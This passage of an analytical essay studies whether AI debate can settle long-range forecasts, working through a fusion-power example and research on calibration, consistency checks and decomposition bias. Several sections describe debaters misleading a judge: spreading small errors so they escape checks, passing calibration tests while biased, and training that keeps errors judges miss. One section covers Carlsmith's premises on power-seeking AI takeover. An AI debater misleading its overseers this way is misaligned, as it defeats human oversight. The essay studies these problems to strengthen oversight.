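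This makes it hard to settle a long-range debate with near-term events, because two forecasters can agree about the next few years and still disagree widely about what follows. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the idea that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Both sides can learn from an event in 2030 how capable AI has become without learning which of these starting points is right.

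Another highly informative question was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that a change of mind among people one trusts suggests they have learned something important. A future opinion can therefore be informative before the outcome is known, as Arun's method also assumes. But some people still have to base their opinions on evidence about the world rather than on what they expect others to think.

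### Can AI models find the right events?

The conditional trees took dozens of hours of interviews and a team of question writers. AI models could suggest early events with much less human work, and Dai and colleagues tested how good the models' suggestions were. In September 2026 they published results for eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, a model received up to ten news articles and proposed one yes-or-no event whose outcome should become known within a particular 30-day window. The models could not search the web, and each window began after the model's training data ended or, if that date was unknown, after its release.

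The researchers measured each event's effect on the market by comparing the average price of a "yes" bet in the 24 hours before the answer arrived with the average price in the 24 hours after. Since an event either happens or doesn't, they could see only one of the two possible price changes, so they used the KL divergence of the new price from the old one. If prices are sound probabilities and the event causes the change, this divergence averages out to the value of information over many questions.

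| Source of the events | Average value of information |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 bits |
| A randomly chosen time | 0.007 bits |
| The best time, chosen afterwards | 0.129 bits |

For a market at 20%, a move to 26% is about 0.016 bits, and a move to 24% is about 0.007 bits. Only the three models in the table were clearly better than picking a time at random. The last row is too high a standard for any forecaster, because the largest movement in a month may come from news nobody could have expected. More capable models tended to choose better events, with a correlation of 0.90 between their scores and a general index of ability. The researchers could not test the newest models, because their training data might have included the answers, so today's leading models may well do better.

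A small change in a question's wording can greatly change how much its answer reveals. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed almost the same question but also required criminal charges. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the market moved by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and moved the market by 0.002 bits. A debater could look cooperative by offering the judge an early test that will reveal almost nothing.

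Dai and colleagues also gave three other models the proposed events along with their answers. With events from Claude Opus 4.6, these forecasters' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. This confirms that the events were relevant, but in real use nobody would have the answers yet. A problem with the market measure is that other news may move the price on the same day. A question about 2040 may also have too few traders to produce a useful price.

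### Whether short-range skill carries over

The judge could use near-term events to decide which forecaster to trust, instead of looking for events that bear on the forecast itself. If Bob has done better than Alice on hundreds of questions about the next month, perhaps the judge should trust his forecast for 2040 over hers.

One test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which in 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on the risks in question. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their views on the risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less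 worried than the rest.

This shows that a judge could not have used the short-range record to choose between the worried and unworried participants. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, because nobody knows yet whose views about 2100 are right. Superforecasters and experts also had nearly the same accuracy overall, and individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

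The choice of questions also matters. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. A judge who looked only at AI questions would trust the experts more, but the full set of 38 questions gives no reason to prefer either group. Each debater would ask the judge to use the record that suits them.

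Tetlock and colleagues have better evidence because they waited to see whether long-range forecasts came true. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. By then India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested nuclear weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers.

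Over the whole period, specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both generalists and forecasts based on how often such changes actually occurred. Their average Brier score was 0.02 at five years and 0.05 at 25. Specialists on borders did no better than generalists, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues also measured how well people separated the events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

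| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

So the group that was better at five years was still better at 25, and its lead had grown. The reply adopts an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators. A country needs particular technology and a strong motive to build a bomb, and someone who knows the subject can check for both. Borders change for many reasons that vary by case, so knowledge of one dispute helps little with the next.

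Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about this result. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and some of the questions were easy. The specialists' success also depended on the period being fairly calm. In 1997 they gave nuclear war within ten years an average chance of 5%, while the others gave it 13%. If such a war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse, and a judge who had trusted them because of their excellent record would have been less prepared.

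Fusion seems to fall between proliferation and borders. The physics and engineering resemble proliferation, because a power station depends on certain things working and experts can see whether they do. Investors' decisions over the next decade may be more like borders. A judge might therefore trust a forecaster's record on engineering schedules when assessing the construction step, but give that record less weight when assessing finance.

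### A judge who cannot wait

If a grid operator has to decide in December 2026 whether to plan for fusion power by 2040, most of this evidence will arrive too late. Even SPARC's result is due in 2027 at the earliest, and on the figures above it would probably move the forecast by only three points. Recursive forecasting could give the operator a forecast today, but the operator would have to trust that the rewards had produced an honest answer over 156 steps, when nobody has tested the method over even a few steps.

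Waiting also settles only part of the argument. Once SPARC has run, the judge will know whether the first step in the chain succeeded. The judge will still have to decide how much that success should raise the chance of a power station by 2040, and Alice and Bob can argue about that conditional step in 2029 much as they would today.

Before SPARC runs, the judge can at least make Alice and Bob each write down their forecast for 2040 if it succeeds and if it fails, so that neither can reinterpret the result later. They could also each state how likely SPARC is to succeed, and the judge could score those estimates once the result is known. But a single score would show very little, because it usually takes many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better, and the whole fusion chain has only five steps.

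Waiting for evidence is riskier for some decisions than for others. An investor can pay for a project in stages and stop if SPARC fails, so the early result is valuable even though it leaves most of the uncertainty about 2040. A grid operator has less freedom, because the most informative event in the chain is the completion of ARC, which might come in 2037. An operator who waited until then might have only three years left to build something else.

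## How small errors add up along a chain and when a judge could notice

A grid operator who has to decide now must rely on a chain of figures that nobody can yet check against the outcome. The judge may find each figure about right and still accept a forecast that is badly wrong.

### Ten steps, each five points too high

The debaters can split each of the five steps in the fusion chain in two.

| Original step | First half | Second half |
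|---|---|---|
| Net power | SPARC starts operating | SPARC yields net energy |
| Licence | The company files a complete application | Regulators approve it |
| Finance | A lead investor commits | Other investors supply the rest |
| Construction | Suppliers deliver the main parts | Builders finish ARC |
| Sale | ARC passes its tests | ARC sells electricity to the grid |

Suppose that each of the ten steps has a true probability of 0.90 once the earlier steps have happened, and that Alice estimates each at 0.95. (These figures are more favorable to fusion than the earlier ones, and are the same for every step to keep the arithmetic simple.) The true probability of all ten steps is 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and Alice's forecast is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. An error of five percentage points at each step becomes an error of 25 points in the forecast.

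To notice the error at one step, the judge needs a record of comparable cases. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for how many. If p₀ is Bob's figure, p₁ is Alice's and δ is the difference between them, the number is

N ≥ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]².

With the constants 1.645 and 0.842, the judge will wrongly accept Alice's figure 5% of the time if Bob is right, and will accept it 80% of the time if she is right. If Bob's figure is 0.90 and Alice's is 0.95, N is about 183. If the judge instead presumes that Alice is right until the record shows otherwise, about 150 cases are enough. Her list of first-of-a-kind power stations had 20 cases, which is too few for either test.

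Splitting the chain more finely makes the error harder to see. In every row of this table, the true forecast is 0.35 and Alice's is 0.60.

| Steps in the chain | True chance of each step | Alice's figure | Cases needed to test one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 23 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 183 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 363 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran into the same problem in their work on doubly-efficient debate when they allowed steps with random results. In an argument with T steps, errors of about 1/T at each step can add up to a large change in the conclusion. Their theorem therefore depends on a number K, which limits how much the argument can magnify such errors. To rule on one disputed step, the judge samples it a number of times proportional to K², which saves work only if K is well below √T. If the debaters keep splitting the same forecast,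 K grows in proportion to T, so the theorem guarantees no saving. A chain like this is also fragile by the measure ρ. Sampling has a more basic problem here too, because a judge cannot repeat the building of ARC the way they can ask more people whether a scientific study is flawed.

### How much one leaf can tell the judge

The KL divergence shows how much evidence a single result carries against Alice's figure. At one step it is

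0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.021 nats,

and for the final outcome it is

0.35 × ln(0.35/0.60) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.40) ≈ 0.127 nats.

The final outcome therefore provides about six times as much evidence as the result of one step. A step succeeds nine times in ten, which slightly favours Alice, and fails once in ten, which favours Bob by 2 to 1. Even a judge who watched the chain until a step failed or all ten succeeded would get only 0.135 nats of evidence, barely more than the final outcome alone provides.

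This is a problem for a debate that settles a single leaf. In the prime-counting game, one false leaf was enough to refute Alice's total. Here, if Bob proves that one step's probability should be 0.90, not 0.95, the judge has grounds to lower the forecast only from 0.60 to 0.57. If the judge rejected Alice's whole forecast over that five-point error, almost every honest forecaster would lose too, since hardly anyone can estimate ten such steps to within five points each.

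Training might still discourage the error, because it averages over many debates. If the judge scored Alice and Bob on one step with the logarithmic rule, Alice would score 0.021 worse on average. In a single debate, luck would typically change the difference between their scores by about ten times that much, but the penalty would become detectable over thousands of debates. That requires thousands of leaves whose results somebody can look up.

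### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The chain multiplies probabilities, so the errors add when expressed as logarithms. Stating 0.95 instead of 0.90 is an error of ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.054. If all ten steps have this error, the total is 0.54, and the forecast is too high by a factor of e^0.54 ≈ 1.72.

If the errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high, many of them cancel. Their total then typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, to √10 × 0.054 ≈ 0.17, which is a factor of 1.19. A true forecast of 0.35 would usually come out between 0.29 and 0.41, which most people could accept. The gap between shared and independent errors widens quickly in longer chains. With 40 steps, the factor is about 1.4 for independent errors and 8.7 for shared ones.

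Real errors are probably somewhere in between. If each step has a typical error of σ and any two errors have a correlation of r, the typical total is

σ × √(n + n(n − 1)r).

With r = 0 this is the square-root rule, and with r = 1 the total is proportional to n. A correlation of 0.2 gives a factor of 1.33 over ten steps. Once a chain has more than about 1/r steps, the shared part of the error contributes more than the rest, so even a weak common bias matters in a long chain.

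The figures in a fusion forecast probably share a bias, because somebody who is too hopeful about the technology will probably be too hopeful about the engineering, the investors and the regulators. If one AI system supplies all ten figures, they also come from the same training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI systems to do safety research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. A forum post with the same title adds that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

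Spreading the error evenly across steps also helps a debater who wants to mislead the judge, because her opponent will look for the weakest step. Suppose Alice presents the same table, with ten steps at 0.95, but nine of the figures are right and one step has a true chance of only 0.55. The true forecast is again 0.35 and hers is again 0.60. One result at the bad step now gives 0.68 nats of evidence against her, about 33 times as much as before, and seven comparable cases would be enough to test it.

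Alice could do this without planning to. If training rewards her for winning, it will tend to remove the errors that judges catch and keep those they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts the same for AI research in general, with the remaining mistakes concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. No one seems to have tested whether trained debaters spread their errors this way.

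### One bad step among many sound ones

Some errors will still be large and confined to one place. An honest debater may misread a date, or an obfuscated argument may have only one false leaf. If Bob cannot say where the error is, the judge can check some leaves at random. If one of n leaves is false, checking k different leaves has a k/n chance of finding it. Three checks on the ten-step chain find it 30% of the time. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, 100 checks find it about 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take 973.

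Random checks work much better if there are many bad leaves. If 5% of the leaves are bad, about 60 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one, however large the tree is. This assumes that the judge will recognise a bad leaf, which is reasonable if someone has given a probability of 0.95 to a claim that deserves 0.55. But if every step is five percentage points too high, any check will land on a wrong figure, and the judge will probably approve it because the error is so small.

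For mathematical proofs, a few random checks can be enough. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem shows that one can rewrite a proof so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of exposing an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this fails when the steps depend on human judgments that the checker can get only by asking. The rewriting needs an exact definition of a correct step, and nobody has one for a step such as "investors will probably pay".

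The judge may also be badly wrong about a few leaves. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of possible questions, ε. Alice then wins only if her argument survives whatever he changes. This protects against a judge who is wrong about a few questions when no one knows which, but it doesn't suit a chain, because Bob can break even a sound chain by overruling one step. It also doesn't help if the judge is slightly too optimistic about everything, because the post assumes that the judge is right about nearly all questions. A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that more experts with more time could provide better answers to some of them.

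### Debating the total as well as the parts

The first row of the table suggests that Bob would do better to argue about the overall probability than about the individual steps, since it would take only 23 comparable projects to tell 0.60 from 0.35. He could list 23 energy projects that had got about as far as Commonwealth has now and show that 8 of them were selling power by the planned date. Alice would then have to say which of her ten figures is too high, or why fusion is different.

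This seems to be the most useful remedy for a shared error, because the error is largest in the total. But whole projects are rarer than single steps and differ in more ways, so Bob may not find 23 that Alice will accept. If he finds six, the judge will have a rough estimate for the whole and a more detailed one built from parts, with no obvious way to choose between them.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested what such a gap means when both figures come from the same AI model. He gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and asked for the probability of an event. In separate conversations, he asked for other probabilities that can be used to calculate the same answer. He built the problems so that the true probability was known. The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from the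 calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. Some other models had much larger gaps, especially when a claim required several linked sub-claims to all be true and the records described the evidence in words instead of numbers.

In all seven models, the gap between the direct and calculated answers correlated with the direct answer's error, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is expected, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Which answer was better depended on the model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers differed widely, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had the smaller average error. A judge who sees a wide gap should look harder at both answers, but has no general rule for choosing between them.

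A gap between 0.35 and 0.60 would count as large in Potash's test. But if Alice can see her table, she will not reveal a gap, because she can multiply the entries and give a matching total. The judge would have to ask a saved copy of her that has not seen the table about the total, as in cross-examination. If that copy is as optimistic about the whole as Alice is about the parts, the judge will find no gap.

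### Pooling the steps of many debates

The judge could collect the 183 comparable cases from many debates, since no single debate will supply that many for one step. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 95% of the events they give a 95% chance happen. To check Alice's calibration, the judge could gather every step she has put at 0.95, on any subject, wait for the results and count how many turned out true.

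This would not take many debates. Suppose each has a ten-step chain like the one for fusion, and the first two steps resolve within a year. The second can be tested only if the first succeeds, so each chain supplies 1.9 results on average, and about 100 debates would supply 183 results. An AI system could take part in that many debates in an afternoon. The results might not be independent, since one recession could make the finance steps fail in dozens of chains, so the judge would probably need several times as many debates.

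The test needs so few results only because the judge decided in advance to compare 0.95 with 0.90. Detecting miscalibration of any kind takes far more data. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that detecting an average error of two percentage points takes more than 10,000 results, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above ten points are reliably detectable. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that even an unlimited number of results may not be enough unless the errors vary smoothly with the stated probability. Otherwise a forecaster could be too high at 0.951, too low at 0.952, and so on, in a pattern too fine to detect.

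Alice can also pass the test and still mislead the judge. Suppose half the steps in all her debates are formalities certain to happen, the other half have a true chance of 0.90, and she says 0.95 every time. Then 95% of the steps happen, and her record is perfectly calibrated. But if all ten steps in the fusion chain have a true chance of 0.90, her forecast for the whole chain is 0.60 when it should be 0.35.

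*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves a general version of this. Over the long run, an expert who has to pass a calibration test can blur different cases together, but cannot raise the average of all the forecasts. So pooling restrains Alice, because if she is too high about fusion she has to be too low about something else. But she can choose to be too low about formalities, where that does her little harm. A proper scoring rule would penalise the blurring, but in this example her average Brier score would be only 0.0025 worse than an honest forecaster's. The judge could sort the steps by subject and difficulty instead, though each group would then need its own 183 results.

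Alice could be well calibrated without knowing anything about what she is forecasting. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, who showed that someone with no knowledge of a process can pass a calibration test on it, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random. The judge would also need to see that Alice separates likely events from unlikely ones, which the Brier score partly measures.

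The late steps in the chain are the hardest to check. Alice could give honest probabilities for the two steps that will resolve within a year and put the other eight at 0.95. Her forecast for the whole chain would be 0.54, still far too high, and her record would show no sign of the problem for years. Pooling works best if she can't tell which steps will resolve soon, but the question usually includes the dates.

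### Whether the probabilities fit together

The judge can check immediately whether a debater's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Researchers have tested AI forecasters this way for several years, partly because the tests work for events far in the future. Paleka and colleagues built ten such checks, including one that applies the product rule to two events and a longer version for a chain of three.

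Models tested in 2024 that did well on the checks for conditional probabilities also tended to forecast well. The correlation between inconsistency on the two-event version and the Brier score was as high as 0.92. Other checks were much less informative. On questions made from news articles, models whose probabilities for an event and its opposite came closer to adding up to 100% forecast slightly worse, if anything. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the three-event check on between 30% and 71% of question sets, depending on the questions and the measure.

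Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a stricter test. A Dutch book is a set of bets, placed at the forecaster's own odds, that makes a profit whatever happens. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it and 81.67% for the two combined. Buying the first two bets and selling the third would guarantee a profit. The largest guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the whole set of forecasts is.

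Andrews and Sarkar ran this test on 15 models with questions about share prices. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. More consistent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In more detailed experiments with only GPT-OSS-120B, inconsistency grew when the questions linked several days or two companies, which is discouraging for long chains. Inconsistency also grew when irrelevant remarks were added, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The test worked just as well on questions about trading days two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can answer yet.

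When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions about the next day at once, its inconsistency almost vanished. A debater that writes out a whole chain has the same advantage, so the judge would learn more by putting each question to a separate copy of the debater. Even that test may soon stop being informative. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several experiments in which training made models' probabilities more consistent, and proposes a training penalty for inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. When they adjusted a model's answers to satisfy particular checks, the answers became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

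More recent evidence also suggests that consistency alone adds little. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making related GPT-5.1 forecasts agree. Moving them to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile them made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. The best method used a smaller model trained to read the reasons behind each forecast before changing it. It improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasons. A contradiction seems useful mainly for showing where to reread the argument.

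Consistency tests can expose errors that differ from one question to the next, because such errors are rarely consistent with each other. They can also expose some shared errors. A model that leans towards "yes" will overestimate both the chance that builders finish ARC and the chance that they don't, so the two will add up to more than 100%. But the tests would miss Alice's bias, because she leans towards fusion rather than towards "yes". She gives 95% for success and 5% for failure at every step, and 60% for the whole chain, so no bookmaker could make a certain profit from her. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is sure that every share will rise by exactly 150% is also perfectly consistent.

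## How the choice of sub-claims moves the answer

Alice passed the consistency tests because she was equally optimistic about the parts and the whole. A debater can also push a forecast up or down by choosing which sub-claims to estimate, while keeping every estimate reasonable.

Suppose Bob thinks fusion power before 2040 is unlikely. He lists ten steps from SPARC's first operation to ARC's first sale and gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Alice instead lists ten fusion companies and gives each a 5% chance of selling power in time. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Alice's answer is nearly four times Bob's, though few judges would object to 80% for a step that a well-funded company already plans to take, or to 5% for a company with a design and investors.

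### Long chains make events look unlikely

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against arguments like Bob's. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

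One surprise does not prove a forecast of 2% wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure may have been sensible at the time. He objects to the method, in which he finds three common mistakes.

The first is to estimate the later stages without really imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate passes each of six stages 90% of the time, and a weak one 10% of the time. The candidate has a 50% chance of passing each stage considered on its own, and multiplying the six figures gives 1.6%. The true chance of passing all six is 27%, because a candidate who passes the first stage or two is almost certainly strong. The chance of passing the next stage rises to 82% after one success and 89% after two.

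Debaters who follow Barnes and Christiano's rule assume that the earlier claims are true, so they are at least estimating the right quantity. But Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule adjust too little when the earlier successes are only hypothetical.

The second mistake is to ignore other ways of reaching the outcome. The third is to avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody goes above 80% or 90% for any stage, multiplying enough stages will make any outcome look improbable. Giving Trump 90% and 80% for his last two stages would have sounded overconfident, but those figures multiply to 72%, close to the market's price. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

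Readers objected that naming a fallacy makes it easy to dismiss any multi-stage argument without finding an error in it. One reader who had taken part in Tetlock's tournaments said the top forecasters used the method all the time. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which had around 30 steps. Kaufman, who replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), had also made a version that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed. Another reader still doubted that anyone could estimate so many steps properly. If the early steps succeeded against the odds, the most likely reason would be that cryonics had become popular, which would change nearly every later estimate.

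### Carlsmith's six premises

A well-known long-range forecast has this structure. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the forecast into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Good Judgment later put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, whose median answers from May 2023 appear in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

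| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
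| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith calls his figures unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without listing new figures for the premises. A change of that size needs only small increases in the figures. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the total, and a judge who had accepted the old figures would have trouble rejecting the new ones.

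In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (2021) considers the original 5% far too low and worries that it comes mostly from the format. People who want to look reasonably uncertain choose figures near 50%, which drives the total for n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. His own figures for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he gave quick figures for all six premises, he got 69%. He had guessed that the total would fall, and took this as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

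Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. If his low answer had come from the number of premises, halving that number should have raised it. But this is a weak test, because he knew his earlier answer and admits he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises.

The superforecasters' answers are better evidence. When asked for the chance that all six premises are true, they said 1%, five times the product of their figures for the separate premises. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction, though some of it may come from multiplying medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and those medians multiply to 4%, but the first two forecasters would each consistently put the chance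 of both steps at 18%.

Carlsmith replies to Soares that using fewer premises, or none, can hide how many things have to go a certain way. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone judging that prediction should break it into parts. He thinks that arguments differ in how many separate conditions they really contain, and that a good decomposition shows exactly that many.

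The table also shows where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree. The superforecasters put the first three premises together at 42%, against his 21%, but the last three at 0.5%, against his 25%. They mostly doubt that dangerous AI systems would do enormous damage and then take over. They also doubt that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question for ethics. Someone who saw only the totals might have guessed instead that the superforecasters doubted anyone would build such systems. A judge would find this breakdown useful even if both totals were badly wrong.

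### Long lists make events look likely

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that Carlsmith's model of AI risk requires six conditions to hold together, whereas Soares later argued that any one of several conditions could lead to catastrophe. Listing separate routes to catastrophe has its own bias, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* treats as the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy.

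Psychologists studied the effect long before anyone applied it to AI. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. The theory gives each description a level of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

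P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support tends to rise when somebody "unpacks" a description by naming the ways it could come true. "Homicide" gets less support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two cover the same deaths. If A₁ and A₂ are the only two ways A can happen,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

In an invented example, a judge gives a support of 20 to "a fusion plant sells power before 2040" and 80 to "no fusion plant does", so the judged probability that a plant sells power is 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. Alice unpacks the first description by naming Commonwealth, Type One Energy, Helion and "any other company". Its support rises to 35, which raises the probability to 35/(35 + 80), or about 30%. If Bob instead unpacks the second description, by listing the technical failures, funding crises and late suppliers that could stop every company, its support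 might rise to 140, which would lower the probability to 20/(20 + 140), or 12.5%. Neither debater has told the judge anything false, and they may not have told the judge anything new.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking moves judgments in both directions. The probabilities people give add up to about 100% when there are only two possibilities, and to more than that when there are more than two. The effect is weaker when people estimate how often something happens, so a debate judge might do better to ask how many of 100 companies in Helion's position would succeed.

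*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the excess by random noise. In this model, people estimate a probability by recalling cases, and they misread each case with a small probability d. If the probability they would otherwise have arrived at is p, their average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × p + d.

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. For two possibilities the errors cancel, but the estimates for n separate routes add up to (n − 1) × d more than the estimate for the whole. The same pull would make a long chain look too unlikely. The table shows the effect when d is 5%.

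| Event | Correct probability | Estimated as a whole | Estimated from ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps in a chain, each 95% likely | 60% | 59% | 37% |
| Ten separate routes, each 2% likely | 20% | 23% | 68% |

So a debater can lower the forecast by asking for steps or raise it by asking for routes, even though no estimate in the table is off by more than five percentage points. AI debaters may have the same weakness, since *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models make errors similar to people's when judging probabilities. It tested older models, though, and some recent ones are much more consistent.

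### Two records for one step

Debaters who agree on a tree can still estimate a leaf's probability from different records. For the construction step, Alice uses the count of first-of-a-kind power stations and Bob uses the count of large nuclear projects (both counts are still invented). Alice can argue that ARC's main danger is its novelty, which the first-of-a-kind stations share. Bob can argue that ARC will need shielding and specialised suppliers, as nuclear projects do. Her class gives 40% and his gives 10%. With the rest of the five-step tree unchanged, the full forecast is 21% with her figure and 13% with his.

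This is the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and probability theory does not determine which to use. More data would not resolve Alice and Bob's disagreement. If she found 200 power stations and he found 300 projects, the rates could stay at 40% and 10%, and a judge who checked both counts would find both correct.

A class that shares more features with ARC contains fewer cases. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so the closest class is empty. Suppose the debaters settle on first-of-a-kind nuclear plants and find that 1 of 4 opened in time. That result has a 35% chance if the true rate is 40% and a 29% chance if it is 10%, so it provides almost no evidence about which debater is right.

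The judge could make both debaters name a class before anyone counts, which would stop them from trying ten classes and keeping the most convenient one. This would restrain an AI system less than a person, because the system may already be able to estimate each count. Or the judge could give both classes equal weight, which makes the construction figure 25% and the forecast 17%. But the choice of equal weights is also a matter of opinion, and Bob could shift the average by proposing a third class.

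### The missing branch

If Bob dislikes Alice's reference class, he can attack the leaf that uses it. But checking the leaves one by one would never reveal an omitted route, such as another company's plant, because no leaf covers it. Under the rules for the physics debates, the opponent would have to raise the omission by asking whether the answers together support the conclusion.

A judge who looks only at the tree probably won't notice what it leaves out. *Fault trees* describes experiments with diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into categories. People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out. Splitting one branch into two made that part of the problem seem more important, though adding detail in general had only small effects.

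Once the opponent has named the missing route, someone has to estimate its probability, and the estimate depends on how finely they divide the route. The fusion tree gives all the other companies together, more than 50 of them, a 10% chance. If they are equally promising and their chances are independent, each has only about a 0.2% chance. For a company with engineers, investors and a design, 0.2% seems too low, and even 1% seems cautious. But if each of 50 companies has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, which would raise the full forecast from 21% to 47%.

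The companies depend on the same physics, suppliers and sources of money, so their chances are not independent, and the true total for any given figure would be lower. How much lower is a further judgment that none of the fifty leaves covers.

### Whether models can name their own cruxes

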